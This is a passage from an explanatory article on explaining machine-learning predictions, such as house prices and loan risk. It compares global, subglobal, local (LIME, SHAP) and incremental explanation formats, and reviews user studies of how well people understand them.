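Five data scientists explored a credit model with SUBPLEX in one-hour interviews. Comparing clusters helped them question the model and its explanations. For example, when features that the developers had scrambled still received high contributions, they asked whether the model was overfitted or the explanation method was at fault. But they found it hard to remember and analyse many features at once. Most also distrusted the map because they knew the techniques that reduce many features to two dimensions, and one was confused about what a point's position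 meant. Chan and colleagues did not measure how well anyone understood the model. Since these professionals had trouble with the display, lay users would probably need a much simpler one.

### Splitting where features interact

Regional effect methods use curves instead of factors. To draw a global curve for the time of day in a model of bicycle rentals, the computer sets the hour to 8 in every record, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the model's predictions. It then repeats this for each of the other hours. Without the averaging, each record has its own curve.

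The average can hide large differences between records. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) shows this for such a model, which predicts peaks at commuting times on working days and a single peak for leisure rides on other days. The global curve blends the two patterns and describes neither kind of day well. The cause is an interaction, which means the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

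Their method, GADGET, looks for a split that makes the individual curves within each part as similar as possible, then repeats the search inside each part. An earlier method, REPID, handled one feature at a time, so the curves for hour and temperature could have different regions. GADGET can find one set of regions for several features, so readers have fewer boundaries to learn.

Regional methods and linear model trees can differ in whether they split the inputs. In the example house model, area has the same bent effect however many bathrooms a house has, so the two don't interact. One bent curve for area and one straight line for bathrooms describe the model exactly, so GADGET would not need to divide the houses. The linear model tree has to divide them because a single factor for area can only describe a straight line. King County may be different, since $16k and $57k per bathroom suggest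 that the effect of bathrooms there depends on a house's size.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that automates the choice of which curves to split. It rejects any split that would reproduce less than one additional percentage point of the variation in the model's predictions. For a neural network trained on 17,379 hours of bicycle rentals, one global curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variation. Splitting the curve for hour added 18.7 points, and splitting the curve for temperature added 1.1 more, for a total of 90.2% after rounding. Splitting the curve for working day would have added 5.5 points by itself, but Effector rejected that split because the split for hour already captured the same interaction.

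This is a good safeguard against showing people regions they don't need. But Gkolemis and colleagues go too far when they write that someone who studies the curves and splits understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour. The percentage measures the curves' faithfulness to the model, and a reader may misread or forget them. The hour feature alone has four regions: cooler days off, warmer days off, and working days in each of two years. When the package's developers checked nine other libraries in July 2026, they found almost no support for regional curves, so few people are likely to see this format in standard tools.

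Newer work also questions what it means for a rule to describe a region. "If the area is 2.5 or more, the price is at least $300k" is true of the example model, but two of the four small houses cost that much too. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, search for an input region *A* and an output region *B* that go together in both directions. They score a pair by multiplying two shares:

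(share of inputs in *A* with outputs in *B*) × (share of inputs outside *A* with outputs outside *B*)

For large houses and prices of at least $300k, the score on the eight houses is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With a limit of $400k, it is 1 × 1 = 1, because every large house costs more than that and no small house does. Someone could naturally take a rule about large houses to mean that small houses behave differently, and a high score ensures that they would be right. The pair still gives no way to calculate a price, so it would work better as a heading for a set of factors than as a replacement for them.

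### Who has tested these explanations, and what they cost the reader

Very little of this evidence comes from lay users. The 2020 tests of MUSE, MAME and SUBPLEX involved 55 people, all of whom were data scientists or had research experience or postgraduate study in AI or a related field. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues call their data scientists non-experts only because they did not specialise in finance. Lakkaraju and Caruana do not describe the background of their 44 participants. The newer work on Effector and paired regions improves the methods but measures how well explanations match models, not how well people understand them.

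Bo and colleagues' 2024 interviews come closest to studying lay users. The 14 participants were students of subjects including business, science and the arts. Several found it natural that different kinds of houses should have different factors. One thought the subglobal explanation "a lot more accurate" than the global one because it took more into account, but another preferred fixed factors because they seemed more intuitive. The researchers guided the students through the tasks and did not report their accuracy, so the interviews show that the idea appeals to people but not that they can use it. The later experiment by Bo and colleagues tests whether they can.

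The main drawback of the format is how much the reader has to learn. With *k* groups and *n* factors, there are *k* × *n* numbers. The King County explanation had four features and a constant, so two groups required ten numbers. Splitting each group again would have required twenty numbers and more thresholds.

The format doesn't connect one group's numbers with another's. In the example, the bathroom factor is 20 on both sides, but readers have to compare the two lists to notice this and may memorize it twice. In King County, even the constants were far apart, at −$697k for small houses and −$1.66 million for large ones. A linear model tree also doesn't force its formulas to agree at the boundary. Two nearly identical houses just below and just above 2,500 square feet can therefore get noticeably different estimates from the tree, even if the model being explained predicts almost the same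 price for both. One student interviewed disliked having to remember "two separate sets of factors". An incremental explanation is meant to reduce this burden by presenting the second set as changes to the first.

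## Local explanations: an account of one prediction

A local explanation of why the example model prices the fourth house at $710k leaves out the small-house factors, which are irrelevant to that prediction. Because it covers a single prediction, it can be short and still match the model closely, but it supports few conclusions about other houses. The best-known local methods are LIME and SHAP. Their charts look alike, but the numbers in them mean different things.

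### How LIME fits factors around one case

LIME dates from 2016, and its name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it only needs to see what the model outputs for a given input, so it works with any kind of model. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, describe the procedure, which for a house has four steps:

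1. Create many copies of the house with altered features.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit one set of factors to the model's predictions for the copies.

The last step is the least-squares fit used for global explanations, with a weight π(*z*) for each copy *z*:

minimise Σ_z π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − *w*₁*a* − *w*₂*b*)²

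Here *f*(*z*) is the model's price for the copy, and *a* and *b* are the copy's area and number of bathrooms.

The fourth house has *a* = 4 and *b* = 3. The model predicts prices of $670k and $750k for copies of the house with 3,800 and 4,200 square feet, so an extra 400 square feet adds $80k. It predicts $690k and $730k for copies with two and four bathrooms, so two extra bathrooms add $40k. LIME therefore returns −150 + 200*a* + 20*b*, which is the model's formula for large houses.

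Near the boundary between the two formulas, the area factor depends on how much the copies differ in size from the original house. For the third house (*a* = 3, *b* = 2), copies with 2,600 and 3,400 square feet give a factor of 200. If LIME uses copies with 2,000 and 4,000 square feet, the smaller one falls under the small-house formula and the factor drops to 175. Each factor is a fair summary of the model over some range of areas, but a reader who sees only the factor can't tell how wide that range was.

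LIME also often sorts numerical features into ranges before fitting its model. The number next to "area above 3.5" is then the effect of being in that range, not an amount per square foot, so readers can't use it to work out what a slightly larger house would cost.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, followed in 2017. It divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the model's features, which gives each feature a contribution. Global feature lists are averages of these contributions. Lloyd Shapley proposed this way of dividing a total in 1953, in game theory, to share a payoff among players who had earned it together.

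For the fourth house, the gap is $270k. To divide it among the features, the computer calculates the average predicted price with some features fixed at this house's values and the others left as they are in the data. For instance, to fix the area, it sets all four houses to 4,000 square feet and leaves their numbers of bathrooms unchanged. The model then predicts prices of $670k, $690k, $690k and $710k.

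| Features fixed at the fourth house's values | Average price ($k) |
|---|---|
| None | 440 |
| Area | 690 |
| Bathrooms | 460 |
| Area and bathrooms | 710 |

Fixing the area raises the average by $250k and fixing the bathrooms raises it by $20k, whichever the computer fixes first. SHAP therefore gives the two features contributions of +250 and +20, which bring the average from 440 up to 710.

The order matters when features interact. Suppose a bathroom added $60k to large houses and still added $20k to small ones. Fixing the number of bathrooms at the fourth house's value would then raise the average by $30k if the computer did it first and by $60k if it did it last. SHAP would report the mean of the two, $45k. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but a reader couldn't tell from the $45k that the value of a bathroom depends on the size of the house.

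Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, give the general formula for the contribution φᵢ of feature *i*:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [*f*(S with *i*) − *f*(S)]

F is the set of all features, and S runs over every group of features without *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With two features, each of the two orders gets a weight of one half. Even twelve features form 4,096 possible groups, so SHAP software usually estimates the result from a sample of groups or uses a faster exact method that works only for decision trees.

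### Factors and contributions are different quantities

A LIME chart and a SHAP chart for the fourth house could both show a long bar for area and a short one for bathrooms, but the bars measure different things in each chart.

| | Starting point ($k) | Area | Bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local factor | – | 200 per 1,000 sq ft | 20 per bathroom |
| Factor times the house's value ($k) | −150 | +800 | +60 |
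| SHAP contribution ($k) | 440 | +250 | +20 |

The last two rows both add up to 710, but from different starting values. Multiplying the factors by the house's values gives contributions that are added to the formula's constant, −150. SHAP's contributions are relative to an average house, so the +20 for bathrooms reflects one bathroom more than the average of two. This equals the bathroom factor only because the difference is exactly one.

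The second house has two bathrooms, which is the average, so SHAP gives its bathrooms a contribution of zero. A third bathroom would still raise the model's price by $20k, as the local factor correctly indicates. An owner who mistook the contribution for the factor might conclude that the model ignores bathrooms and that adding one would be pointless.

Collaris and colleagues describe this as a difference in "actionability". If LIME gives a feature a large number, a small change to that feature should change the prediction, but this isn't always true with SHAP. SHAP's numbers do always add up to the prediction, though, while LIME's formula may give a different value.

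SHAP's contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the computer compares the fourth house only with the two large houses, whose average price is $600k, area contributes $100k instead of $250k and bathrooms contribute $10k instead of $20k. The house, the model and the prediction haven't changed. A SHAP chart is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows the comparison group.

### Using one house's explanation for another

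LIME's formula for the fourth house is also exact for the third, since both are large. For the second house it gives $290k, which is $50k below the model's price. For the first and smallest house, with 1,000 square feet and one bathroom, it gives −150 + 200 + 20 = 70, while the model gives 220. Someone who uses the formula on that house therefore underestimates the model's price by $150k, even though the explanation is faithful within its scope.

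A reader is unlikely to notice this from the explanation alone, because local explanations seldom include a rule, such as "area 2.5 or more", that shows where they stop applying. Anchor's rules are an exception. SHAP gives no formula to reuse, but people can carry over a general impression, such as "area adds a lot". That impression would be wrong for the first house, where area subtracts $200k from the average.

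A person who sees many local explanations might still infer how the model works in general. Experiments can test whether people do this.

### Which local methods help people predict

Hase and Bansal ran one of the most careful tests in 2020, with 32 students. The models either predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 or classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward-simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. They couldn't look at the examples while predicting, so the test measured the understanding they retained. In the counterfactual test, students could see the explanations while predicting the model's output for edited cases.

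The study tested LIME, Anchor, a prototype method that shows a similar known case, and a "decision boundary" method that lists edits that would flip the prediction. It also tested a composite explanation that combined all four. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell after students saw explanations. The two columns on the right regroup the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Census records | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual test |
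|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on census records and the prototype's change on counterfactual tests were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points, and with 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance. Some combinations of method and dataset also rested on only a few students. The study is better evidence that most local explanations don't produce large gains than that LIME is the best of them.

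LIME's advantage on census records is at least plausible. Every record has the same few features, so what a student learns about working hours from one person's record can help with the next, whereas the words that matter in one film review may not appear in another.

One of the reviews shows how an explanation can be too narrow to help. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor explained this with a rule that had one condition, that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't be used to predict the model's output. LIME was no more helpful, because it gave tiny weights to all five words it listed. After seeing explanations, students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

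Students gave the composite explanation an average rating of 5.1 out of 7 on census records, second only to LIME's 5.4, although it had raised their accuracy on those records by only 0.3 percentage points. The students had more training than most lay users, but some still found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples when they had to make predictions.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

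People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their studies, people rated their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena lower after explaining how these worked than they had before. The effect is weaker for facts such as the names of capitals, where people can easily check whether they know the answer.

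This is partly because people mistake knowing the parts of a system for knowing how the parts work together. They also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. Local explanations could encourage both errors. A SHAP chart lists each important feature with a number but does not show the interactions that produced that number.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce this illusion. Forty people recruited through a university took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 others took part online without one. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They acted as private lenders, helped by a random forest that estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features.

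The explanations appeared in a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could sort the table, load other requests and enter invented borrowers to see what the model predicted, so they had much more to work with than a static chart.

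After exploring the table for up to ten minutes, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked in general. They then took an eight-question quiz. In six questions, they placed a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and in the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Finally, they saw the correct answers. The online group had an extra stage at the start, in which they saw predictions without explanations.

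Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of each value and how features might interact.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
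| Taking the quiz | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Online participants rated their understanding significantly higher after seeing SHAP explanations, but quiz scores were low. People with a moderator answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions correctly, and people online answered 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups did significantly better than chance, but only by about one question. After seeing their quiz results, online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

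The two groups lost confidence at different points. In the moderated group, ratings fell significantly when people had to write down how the model worked, as in the original psychological studies. In the online group, the only significant fall came after people saw their results. Online participants spent less than four minutes on average exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten in the moderated group. They were also more confident in their quiz answers, though they did slightly worse.

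The moderated group provides better evidence for the illusion because those participants lowered their ratings before anyone told them they were wrong. A poor quiz result would lower most people's ratings, regardless of why they had been confident. The study also can't show whether SHAP helped people predict, because everyone who took the quiz had seen explanations. The small rise in the online ratings could partly reflect the extra time people had spent with the model.

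Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest why the scores were low. They understood the explanations of individual borrowers but struggled to judge how typical these were. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other features, then found a borrower who didn't fit. Others remembered a striking case as a general rule, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and overlooked another feature that had contributed to the prediction. Some assumed that more dependents would always change the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they didn't.

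Also in 2021, Chromik tried to help people with this step in *Making SHAP Rap*. His display placed a summary of each feature's contributions across all the data next to the local explanations, marked unusual contributions with a warning and added short texts. Sixteen people tried it and rated their understanding at 4.07 on a similar scale, but six of them did worse than guessing on a quiz. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the additions helped the others.

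More recent work has mostly tried to make SHAP easier to read. In 2025, Dwiyanti and colleagues added text from a language model to SHAP charts about liver disease. Five lay users rated the charts alone 1.55 out of 5 for understandability, and charts with text tailored to the topic and the reader 3.28. The increase is large, but the sample is tiny, and the illusion of explanatory depth is a good reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of understanding. The language model's text also sometimes mixed up the average prediction and the patient's prediction, until the researchers defined both in the model's instructions.

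### How the choice of chart affects understanding

SHAP's contributions can appear as a plain bar chart, a waterfall plot or a force plot. A waterfall plot starts at the average prediction and places the bars end to end until they reach the model's prediction for this case. A force plot puts all the contributions on one line, where the positive and negative ones meet at the prediction from opposite sides.

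In two experiments published in 2026, Collaris and colleagues asked 546 people questions about charts that explained the predicted prices of houses in Boston. The questions covered the size and direction of each contribution and how the contributions combine. People did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, and seemed to do worse with force plots. Experience with charts or AI made no difference to this pattern. The researchers had expected waterfall and force plots to work better than bar charts, because they show how the contributions add up. The questions tested whether people could read a chart, which is easier than predicting what the model will do with another house.

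*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of displays. Its 818 participants, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, took part in a series of surveys about a model that approved or refused loans. In the first six surveys, each person saw one type of display for the same set of applicants and answered questions about what the model had decided, which feature mattered most, and which features had pushed the decision towards yes or no.

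| Display | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 |
| Anchor | 23.0 |

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave every display the same contributions and ranked the features in the same order, using SHAP's ranking by default. The displays differed in presentation, so LIME's position at the top does not mean that its way of calculating factors is better. Displays that stated the size and direction of each feature's effect did much better than those that left people to infer them.

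A follow-up experiment confirmed that this link was causal. It used ceteris-paribus profiles, which are graphs that show how a prediction would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. Adding numbers that appeared under the mouse pointer and gave the size and direction of each feature's effect raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations.

Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles scored low partly because the questions involved ranking features, which these graphs aren't designed to do. For the fourth house in the example, such a graph would show the line for area bending at 2,500 square feet. Anyone predicting the prices of other houses would need this information, which neither the LIME factors nor the SHAP contributions contain.

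Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have led to a different result. For the fourth house, one could be "the price would be $750k if the area were 4,200 square feet". In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judging loan applications reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on features. Twelve participants found rules useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they lacked clarity and gave no reasoning. These are self-ratings again, so they may reflect which explanations feel complete more than which ones people can use.

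Counterfactuals come in several kinds. Goedhart, Birbil and Faisal (2026) distinguish those that give a single point, such as 4,200 square feet, from those that give an interval, such as 4,200 square feet or more. They note that hardly any experiments have compared these kinds, so a poor result for one may not apply to the others.

### Better understanding can lower trust

Kaufman and colleagues used a biased loan model, which approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. People who scored higher on comprehension tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias. Once the researchers took perceived bias into account, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

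To check this, they trained a second model with nearly equal approval rates for men and women and for older and younger applicants. Participants who saw this model explained with the same kind of display perceived less bias, and their trust was 0.44 standard deviations higher. Lower trust can therefore be a sign that an explanation has helped people notice a model's faults, and a study that counts higher trust as success may favor displays that obscure them.

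Trust also depended on things that had little to do with understanding. Participants trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan. When the researchers complicated the display by adding ceteris-paribus graphs, participants perceived less bias and trusted the biased model slightly more, although the model behaved the same way and their comprehension scores hardly changed.

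## Incremental explanations: a base summary plus corrections

A local explanation of a large house's price can be badly wrong for a small house. A subglobal explanation covers both, but the reader must learn two full lists of numbers. Bo and colleagues' incremental format is a compromise in which people learn one list for typical cases and then only the changes for special ones. They compare it to physics teaching, in which students learn Newton's mechanics first and the corrections for very high speeds later.

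### Base factors and increments

For the example model, small houses are the typical cases. Their formula supplies the base factors, and large houses get the same factors plus increments:

| | Constant ($k) | Area ($k per 1,000 sq ft) | Bathrooms ($k each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base factors | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Increments if area is 2.5 or more | −250 | +100 | 0 |
| Total for large houses | −150 | 200 | 20 |

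The base factors give the fourth house a price of $560k (100 + 400 + 60). The increments add $150k (−250 + 400), which gives the model's price of $710k. The incremental explanation needs five numbers for this model, one fewer than a subglobal explanation, because a bathroom adds the same amount to every house, so its increment is zero and can be left out.

In general, the surrogate's estimate is

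*ỹ* = Σᵣ (*w*ᵣ + *s*Δ*w*ᵣ) *x*ᵣ

Here *x*ᵣ is the value of feature *r*, *w*ᵣ is its base factor and Δ*w*ᵣ is its increment. The switch *s* is 1 for special cases and 0 for typical ones. The constant counts as the factor of an extra feature whose value is always 1.

The two increments in the example give the right price only when applied together. Someone who forgets both will price the fourth house at $560k, which is $150k too low. Someone who remembers the +100 but forgets the −250 will get $960k, which is $250k too high. Remembering only one increment can therefore be worse than forgetting both, and people do forget selectively. One student interviewed by Bin Rawshan and colleagues could recall only the first factor on the list.

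The wording "add 100 for each thousand square feet above 2.5" avoids this problem. The correction is then 100 × (*a* − 2.5), which equals 100*a* − 250, so a single rate replaces both increments, and the reader already has the threshold. It also removes the −250, which looks like a deduction for being large. The rewording is exact here because the model's two formulas agree at 2,500 square feet. Bo and colleagues do not require the formulas in their explanations to agree at the threshold, and they did not test such a wording.

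### How the penalty removes small corrections

The computer finds the split in much the same way as for a subglobal explanation, and treats the larger group as typical. It then adjusts the base factors and increments together to minimise

Σₖ (*ỹ*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ)² + λ Σᵣ |Δ*w*ᵣ|

The first sum runs over the houses and measures how far the estimates *ỹ* are from the model's predictions *ŷ*. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the increments. The designer sets λ, the weight of this penalty.

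Suppose a bathroom added $22k to the price of a large house and $20k to that of a small one, so that the ideal increment was +2. The four large houses from the eight-house example have two, two, three and three bathrooms. With everything else fixed, an increment of *d* therefore gives a squared error of (2² + 2² + 3² + 3²)(*d* − 2)², or 26(*d* − 2)². Raising *d* slightly above zero reduces this error by 104 times the change in *d*. If λ is 156, the penalty grows by 156 times the change, so the best increment is exactly zero.

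If a bathroom added $60k to large houses, the ideal increment would be +40. The error would at first fall by 2,080 times the change in *d*, which is more than the penalty would rise, so a correction would be worthwhile, and the best value would be +37. The L1 penalty thus deletes small increments and shrinks large ones. A penalty on the squares of the increments would also shrink the small ones, but never to exactly zero, so the reader would have just as many numbers to learn.

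Both effects make the explanation less faithful. For the King County houses, the average gap between explanation and model was $53.8k with incremental factors, compared with $48.5k with subglobal factors and $68.4k with global ones. For the other two models, the gap grew less between subglobal and incremental factors, from 15.5 to 15.7 percentage points of heart-disease risk and from 1.08 to 1.11 miles per gallon.

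Surprisingly, most of the loss in King County came from typical houses. Their average gap was $41.3k, up from $35.1k with subglobal factors, while the gap for large houses rose only from $85.1k to $87.7k. This is probably because both groups share one base factor wherever an increment is zero, so that factor shifts away from the value that best fits typical houses.

The penalty also depends on the units. Measuring area in square feet would turn the increment of 100 into 0.1, which would add almost nothing to the penalty. Statisticians usually rescale features before applying an L1 penalty so that the choice of units does not affect which corrections are kept.

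When Bo and colleagues fitted the incremental formula directly to sale prices, its average error was $139.8k, compared with $132.5k for the random forest. Anyone willing to accept that difference could use the formula as the model, and the explanation would then be exact.

### Why the base factors are not the global factors

The base factors describe only small houses, so they can differ from the global factors, which average over small and large houses. In the example, the base factor for area is 100 and the global factor is 150.

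The base factors depend on the penalty, λ. When λ is zero, they are the factors a subglobal explanation would give for typical houses. When λ is very large, every increment disappears and they become the global factors. In practice, they fall between the two. For King County, the incremental explanation gave $25k per bathroom for all houses, while the subglobal explanation gave $16k for small houses and $57k for large ones.

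An increment of zero means only that a separate correction did not improve the fit enough to justify including it. A reader could easily take it to mean that the model values bathrooms equally in all houses. The subglobal factors suggest that it doesn't, although they may be misleading too, because a fit can attribute some of the effect of area to bathrooms, or the reverse.

Statisticians had already used the same construction to compare groups of patients. *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) calls a general version the "data shared lasso" ("lasso" is the usual name for regression with an L1 penalty). *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso* (Ollier and Viallon, 2015) shows that results can depend on which group is the base. Suppose three groups of houses have bathroom factors of 20, 60 and 60. The second and third groups each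 need an increment of +40 if the first is the base, but only the first needs an increment if the second is the base.

Ollier and Viallon avoid choosing a base group by letting every group differ from a shared set of factors. This suits a statistician looking for differences, but readers could have to apply corrections even to typical houses. Using the largest group as the base may require more numbers in total, but most houses then need no correction.

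### How many numbers each format requires

Bo and colleagues compare the formats by counting factors. In the table below, *n* is the number of factors in one formula, including the constant, and *k* is the number of groups.

| Format | Numbers to learn | Example model | King County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | *n* | 3 | 5 |
| Subglobal | *k* × *n* | 6 | 10 |
| Incremental | at most *k* × *n* | 5 | 8 |
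| Local | *n* for each explanation | 3 per house | 5 per house |

Subglobal and incremental explanations also require the threshold. Local explanations are the shortest to read individually, but remembering the explanations for ten King County houses could mean learning 50 numbers.

The incremental format only reduces the count from ten numbers to eight, and the count may not matter most, since people did about as well with six factors as with three in the 2026 two-class tests by Bin Rawshan and colleagues. The format may help more by showing how the groups are related. For example, it states directly that each thousand square feet adds $120k more in a large house than in a smaller one, which a reader of two separate lists would have to work out by subtraction.

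### The table that users saw

Bo and colleagues presented the explanation as a table that multiplied each feature's value by its factor. The general factors stayed the same for every house. A second column held the changes for houses of 2,500 square feet or more, and showed zeros for smaller houses. Before the main experiment, participants had to answer screening questions about the table. The large house in those questions looked roughly like this:

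| Feature | Value | General factor ($k) | Change if area is 2.5 or more ($k) | Contribution ($k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 2.5 | 25 | 0 | 64 |
| Living area (1,000 sq ft) | 2.8 | 95 | +120 | 600 |
| Construction grade | 9 | 140 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Age (years) | 16 | 3.1 | +0.76 | 62 |
| Adjustment | – | −917 | −371 | −1,290 |

The constant was labeled "Adjustment". Beside the table, users saw the explanation's total of $667k, the model's price of $645k, and a note that the explanation was 3.4% too high. They could also type in other values to see how the estimate changed.

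The contributions in the table add up to $636k instead of $667k. The display rounded most numbers to two significant figures, while the computer used the exact ones, which users could see by hovering over a number. Rounding makes factors easier to remember, but a user who correctly did the arithmetic in their head with the rounded numbers would be off by $31k here.

The corrections also create a jump at the threshold. For a 16-year-old house of exactly 2,500 square feet, they add $300k for area and $12k for age, then subtract $371k. The estimate is therefore about $59k lower than for a nearly identical house just under the threshold. The "above 2.5" wording would remove this jump but might make the explanation less faithful.

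### What 14 students made of it

Bo and colleagues interviewed 14 students before their main experiment. Each student started with the global format and then tried one to three of the others, chosen at random, as time allowed. With each format, the students estimated the price the model would predict for three houses.

Two students thought increments would be easier to remember than two separate lists, one of them because there were fewer numbers. A third liked being told how the factors changed. A fourth was reassured that some factors stayed the same, and took this as a sign that more had been considered in the explanation.

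The correction for area also made sense to a student who expected land to cost more for bigger houses. Another student, commenting on the global explanation, had instead expected extra space to add less to the price of a house that was already large. That student would quickly see from the +120 in the incremental table that this was wrong.

One student found the format logical but "more time-consuming" because of the extra additions. Another believed it would give more accurate values and so speed up decisions. But the format was slightly less faithful than the subglobal one, and Bo and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an explanation that is easy to use also seems more correct. Designers have reason to be wary of this, because people could trust a simpler explanation more than its accuracy justifies.

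The comments about memory were only guesses. Bo and colleagues measured recall in their later experiment with 160 people.

### Charts that add up one prediction

A waterfall plot also builds up to a price step by step, so it is easy to confuse with an incremental explanation. For the fourth house, the plot starts at the average price of $440k, rises to $690k after adding area, and reaches $710k after adding bathrooms.

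Each step in that waterfall plot is one feature's contribution to one price, so the plot has no rule that a reader could apply to another house. In an incremental explanation, the step from $560k to $710k is a correction for the kind of house, and the same rule takes the third house from $440k to its price of $490k.

The steps in a running-sum chart can also depend on their order. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) discusses Break Down, a method that fixes the features one after another and charts the change at each step. If a bathroom added $60k to large houses and $20k to small ones, Break Down would attribute either $30k or $60k to the fourth house's bathrooms, depending on the order, while SHAP would report the average of the two. An incremental explanation could show the interaction directly as "+40 per bathroom in large houses", unless the penalty removed it.

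### Progressive disclosure

In progressive disclosure, an interface starts with a simple view and reveals more detail when the user asks. The idea goes back to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and to word processors that hid their advanced controls from beginners. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, applied it to explanations. They also used "incremental", but for feedback that appears word by word as a person types.

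Their program rated how positive a piece of writing was. One version showed only an overall meter, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before using them, 74 people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. After they had used each version to write about an emotional experience, 37 preferred the coloured words and 37 preferred the plain meter. Thirteen found the colours distracting, although a questionnaire showed no difference in workload between the versions. Some who preferred the plain meter thought it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions used the same model, which only added up the effects of single words.

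Four of the 12 students interviewed saw a conflict between the meter and the colours. Some had assumed the rating was a simple ratio of positive to negative words, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Springer and Whittaker therefore proposed a button that would reveal a short description first, then the most influential words, and then the rest, but they did not test this sequence.

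Later work gives the idea some support. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study by Nourani and colleagues suggesting that people form more accurate ideas of a system if they see a higher-level explanation before detailed ones about single cases. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes plans for a layered explanation that users can expand, but does not yet evaluate it.

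The incremental format also puts simple information first, but when the correction appears depends on the type of case, not on whether the reader asks for it. This matters because the correction changes the answer. If the increments for the fourth house were behind a button, a reader who never pressed it would be left with $560k and no sign that anything was missing.

### Curves, rules and more features

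Bo and colleagues suggest several ways to extend the format. Instead of a base factor, each feature could have a base curve, and special cases could have a second curve to add to it:

*ỹ* = Σᵣ (*f*ᵣ(*x*ᵣ) + *s*Δ*f*ᵣ(*x*ᵣ))

One penalty would remove unnecessary correction curves, and another would keep the rest smooth. The example model would then need no corrections, because a single bent curve for area describes every house. But readers would have to add two curves by eye, which may be harder than adding two numbers.

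Rules could work similarly. A rule with two conditions might cover typical cases, and the same rule with one condition replaced might cover special cases. To keep the rules similar, the computer could turn them into decision trees and count the edits needed to change one tree into another. People may find such rules harder to remember than factors, as they did in the 2026 study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, although that study presented neither form incrementally.

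A third proposal is to start with very few features and add others gradually, which might eventually make a model with 100 features understandable. Bo and colleagues expect this to be hard to test in a short study, because learning about a new feature is harder than adjusting what one knows about a familiar one. The explanation could also use more groups, but each would add another rule and more corrections.

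They have not tested any of these extensions with users. They calculated faithfulness for models of house prices, heart disease and fuel economy, but people used only the version with two groups of houses and four features. They expect less benefit for experts, who can already handle complex data, and warn that even the two-group version may overwhelm people when the subject is unfamiliar or the numbers are awkward, as in medical diagnosis.

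## An experiment comparing all four formats

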